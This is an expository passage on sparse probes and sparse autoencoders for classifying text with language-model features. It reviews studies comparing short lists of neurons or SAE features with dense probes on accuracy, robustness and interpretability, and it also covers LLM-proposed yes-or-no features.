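Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited probes to *k* neurons, the units inside a layer that each produce one activation. They looked for more than 100 properties of text, such as whether it is in French, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method works as follows:

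1. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property.
2. For a small *k*, use an exact search to find the best set of *k* neurons. For a larger *k*, train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer neurons each time.
3. Train a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons.

The exact search is practical only for small lists, as with words.

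In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent a single property, such as French text or code in the language Go. Early layers were harder to interpret. There, they found three neurons that each responded to "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. Those unrelated phrases differed for each neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they looked at.

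A sparse probe can therefore be accurate even if none of its features makes sense on its own. It can also leave out neurons that the language model relies on when other neurons carry the same information, just as OMP left out "orbit".

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to solve the problem of neurons with several meanings by rewriting the activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. It has two parts. The encoder turns a row of activations *h* into a row of feature values *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original row from them:

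ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is the pattern of activations that one feature contributes. A common form of training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The second term is the lasso penalty, applied to feature values instead of weights. It makes most feature values zero for any given token, although different tokens can have different active features. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest values.

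*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The autoencoder replaced 768 activations with 6,144 features, only eight of which could be active for any token. One of these features is active on sports statistics.

As with bags of words, sparse document vectors don't make the classifier sparse. A probe can give a nonzero weight to all 6,144 features. Making it sparse requires the additional step of selecting a few features, with the same kinds of methods used to select words.

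### How accurate is a short list of internal features?

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compares classifiers trained on 1, 20 or 100 SAE features with dense probes on the original activations. The table gives the average accuracy on four tasks, which are film review sentiment, product review sentiment, news topic and emotion.

| Language model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | All activations |
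|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

Accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off, much as it did for words. For GPT-2, 100 features come within a point of the dense probe. They are about 3% of the 3,072 features in the model's SAE, roughly the share of the vocabulary that OMP kept. For the two larger models, 100 features still fall about three points short of the dense probe.

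Better feature selection might narrow that gap. Delisle and Tan ranked features individually by how much information each gives about the label, so a list could contain several that give nearly the same information. OMP or the lasso would avoid some of that redundancy.

Classifiers that use 20 of a language model's internal features seem to beat full-vocabulary word models on some tasks but not others. With Gemma 2, such a classifier labelled 91.2% of short film-review sentences correctly, while logistic regression on words scored 79.1 on a similar dataset in the comparison by Cunha and colleagues. On news topics, the 20-feature classifier scored 79.2% and the word model 91.5. The studies used different test documents and measures, and the word model for news topics had more than ten times as much training data. Even so, the film result suggests that a very short list of features can be accurate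 on short texts if the features take context into account.

### Do sparse probes ever beat dense ones?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a larger test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on them. They compared this with methods that used the activations directly, including ridge logistic regression and small neural networks.

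Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes would help someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. That person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would fall slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels. The researchers had expected sparse probes to help in these harder conditions, because using a few meaningful features should leave less room for overfitting.

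Sparse probes also often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature was active on the English phrase "living room" and identified sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

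In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar weakness in probes trained to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They also tested the probes on prompts from new sources, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules) that were not in the training data. A dense probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on these. Probes with a single SAE feature were clearly worse. Probes with five or more came close to the dense probe on familiar kinds of prompts but lost more accuracy than it did on the new ones.

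The SAE itself caused part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts, and no method of selecting features could have recovered it. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the sparse and dense probes.

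Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. But the share fell to 8.7% once the dense probes could also combine information from the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAEs with a weak alternative.

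In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and reached a similar view. They say the choice of baseline clearly matters but may not explain every disagreement, because the studies also differ in their models, data and feature selection methods. For a known classification task, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on the activations. They see a stronger case for SAEs when someone wants to explore many questions with the same set of features.

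In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues say it is reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of SAEs, but that this is different from believing current SAEs are great.

### A word comes with a meaning

People know what "orbit" means before a classifier selects it, and a text search can confirm how often it occurs in a document. An SAE feature starts out as a number in a list, so someone has to look at texts in which it is active and guess what they have in common. Language models now often make these guesses, which can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian locations with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

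A natural description can also be too broad, as "mentions of living rooms" would have been for the feature that failed in French. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent athletes in particular sports, but the one for hockey turned out to be active on words about Canada. A neuron for titles of research papers had an almost perfect F-measure, yet more than half of its activity came from section headings. The test data contained too few section headings to reveal this.

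An inactive feature is also harder to interpret than a missing word. If the count for "orbit" is zero, the word isn't in the document. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an SAE can spread one concept over several features, or represent part of it with a more specialised feature. A feature for "sport" might then be inactive on an article about tennis because a tennis feature is active instead.

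Kerrigan and colleagues saw some of these difficulties when five PhD students who study interpretability tried their tool. Some students found features that they couldn't interpret, or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with test sentences. A feature's value for one word can depend on text much earlier in the document, so the value may change when a short passage is copied out on its own. Most of the students also wanted to see all the features active in a given text, which is easy to show for a word model.

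The lists of features can also be unstable. When Delisle and Tan retrained a GPT-2 SAE from a different random start, about 47 of its 50 most important features had no close match. They made the important features far more repeatable by handling one dominant direction in the activations separately, but this changed the accuracy of 20-feature classifiers by less than a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that matches became more common with more training data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data where the true features were known and found that they recovered only 9% of them.

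Internal features help people find faults in a dataset. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for detecting harmful prompts was active on question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat any question as harmless. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running their main tests. These corrections probably helped the dense probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered through a punctuation feature that the AI texts in a collection of human and AI writing ended with a full stop more often than the human texts.

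Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same fault without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over other text and looking at the tokens it scored highest. A word model that counts punctuation marks would probably have exposed the question marks too, with very little computation. But many word models discard punctuation, and word counts don't show how a text ends.

### Training the features for the task

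Most SAEs learn from general text, so only a few of their features are relevant to any one classification task. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an SAE on the task's own documents, together with a small classifier. The classifier must reproduce the language model's decisions using only a limited block of the SAE's features, which pushes the relevant information into that block. Another training term limits how many documents each feature can be active in. Without this limit, some features are active in almost every document and largely duplicate one another.

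Their method needs 10,000 to 100,000 sentences. Its features had more consistent meanings than those from four other ways of extracting concepts, but it came second in how strongly removing a feature changed the language model's decisions. They measured consistency by using a separate language model to judge how similar the sentences that activate a feature are. This is quicker than asking people, but a group of similar sentences may still have no obvious common theme.

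### Features that a language model proposes

Another approach uses a language model to produce features that people can read. Kerrigan and colleagues present HypotheSAEs, a system that selects the SAE features that best predict a label and has a language model describe them in plain language. The descriptions serve as hypotheses about how texts relate to the label. The reader gets sentences instead of feature numbers, but each description is still a guess about what a feature does.

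A more direct design reverses the order, so that the meaning of each feature is known before selection, as it is with words. A language model reads some labelled documents and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the reviewer call the film boring?" It then answers every question for every document, and the lasso or OMP selects the answers to a few questions as features. Unlike a word count, an answer can take context into account. For the review "Never dull", the count for "dull" is one, but the answer to the question about boredom should be no.

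The final classifier can be as simple as a word model with ten weights, and someone could check its arithmetic just as easily. But the difficult part of the decision now happens when the language model answers the questions. If it misreads a sarcastic review, the weights won't show why. A question such as "Does the reviewer like the film?" is an extreme case, because it almost repeats the label. The lasso would probably select it first and might need little else. The classifier would be sparse and accurate, but its single weight wouldn't show how the language model reached its answer.

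This design is also much more expensive than counting words. With fifty proposed questions and 1,000 training documents, it needs 50,000 answers before selection can begin. If ten questions are kept, every new document needs ten more answers. Keeping fewer questions therefore saves money as well as reading time, whereas removing words from a word model saves almost no money per document.

The answers also need checking. A program can count the word "dull" without error, but a person has to read the review to confirm that the reviewer found the film boring. Checking ten questions on a sample of 200 documents takes 2,000 judgements, and people will disagree about some of them.
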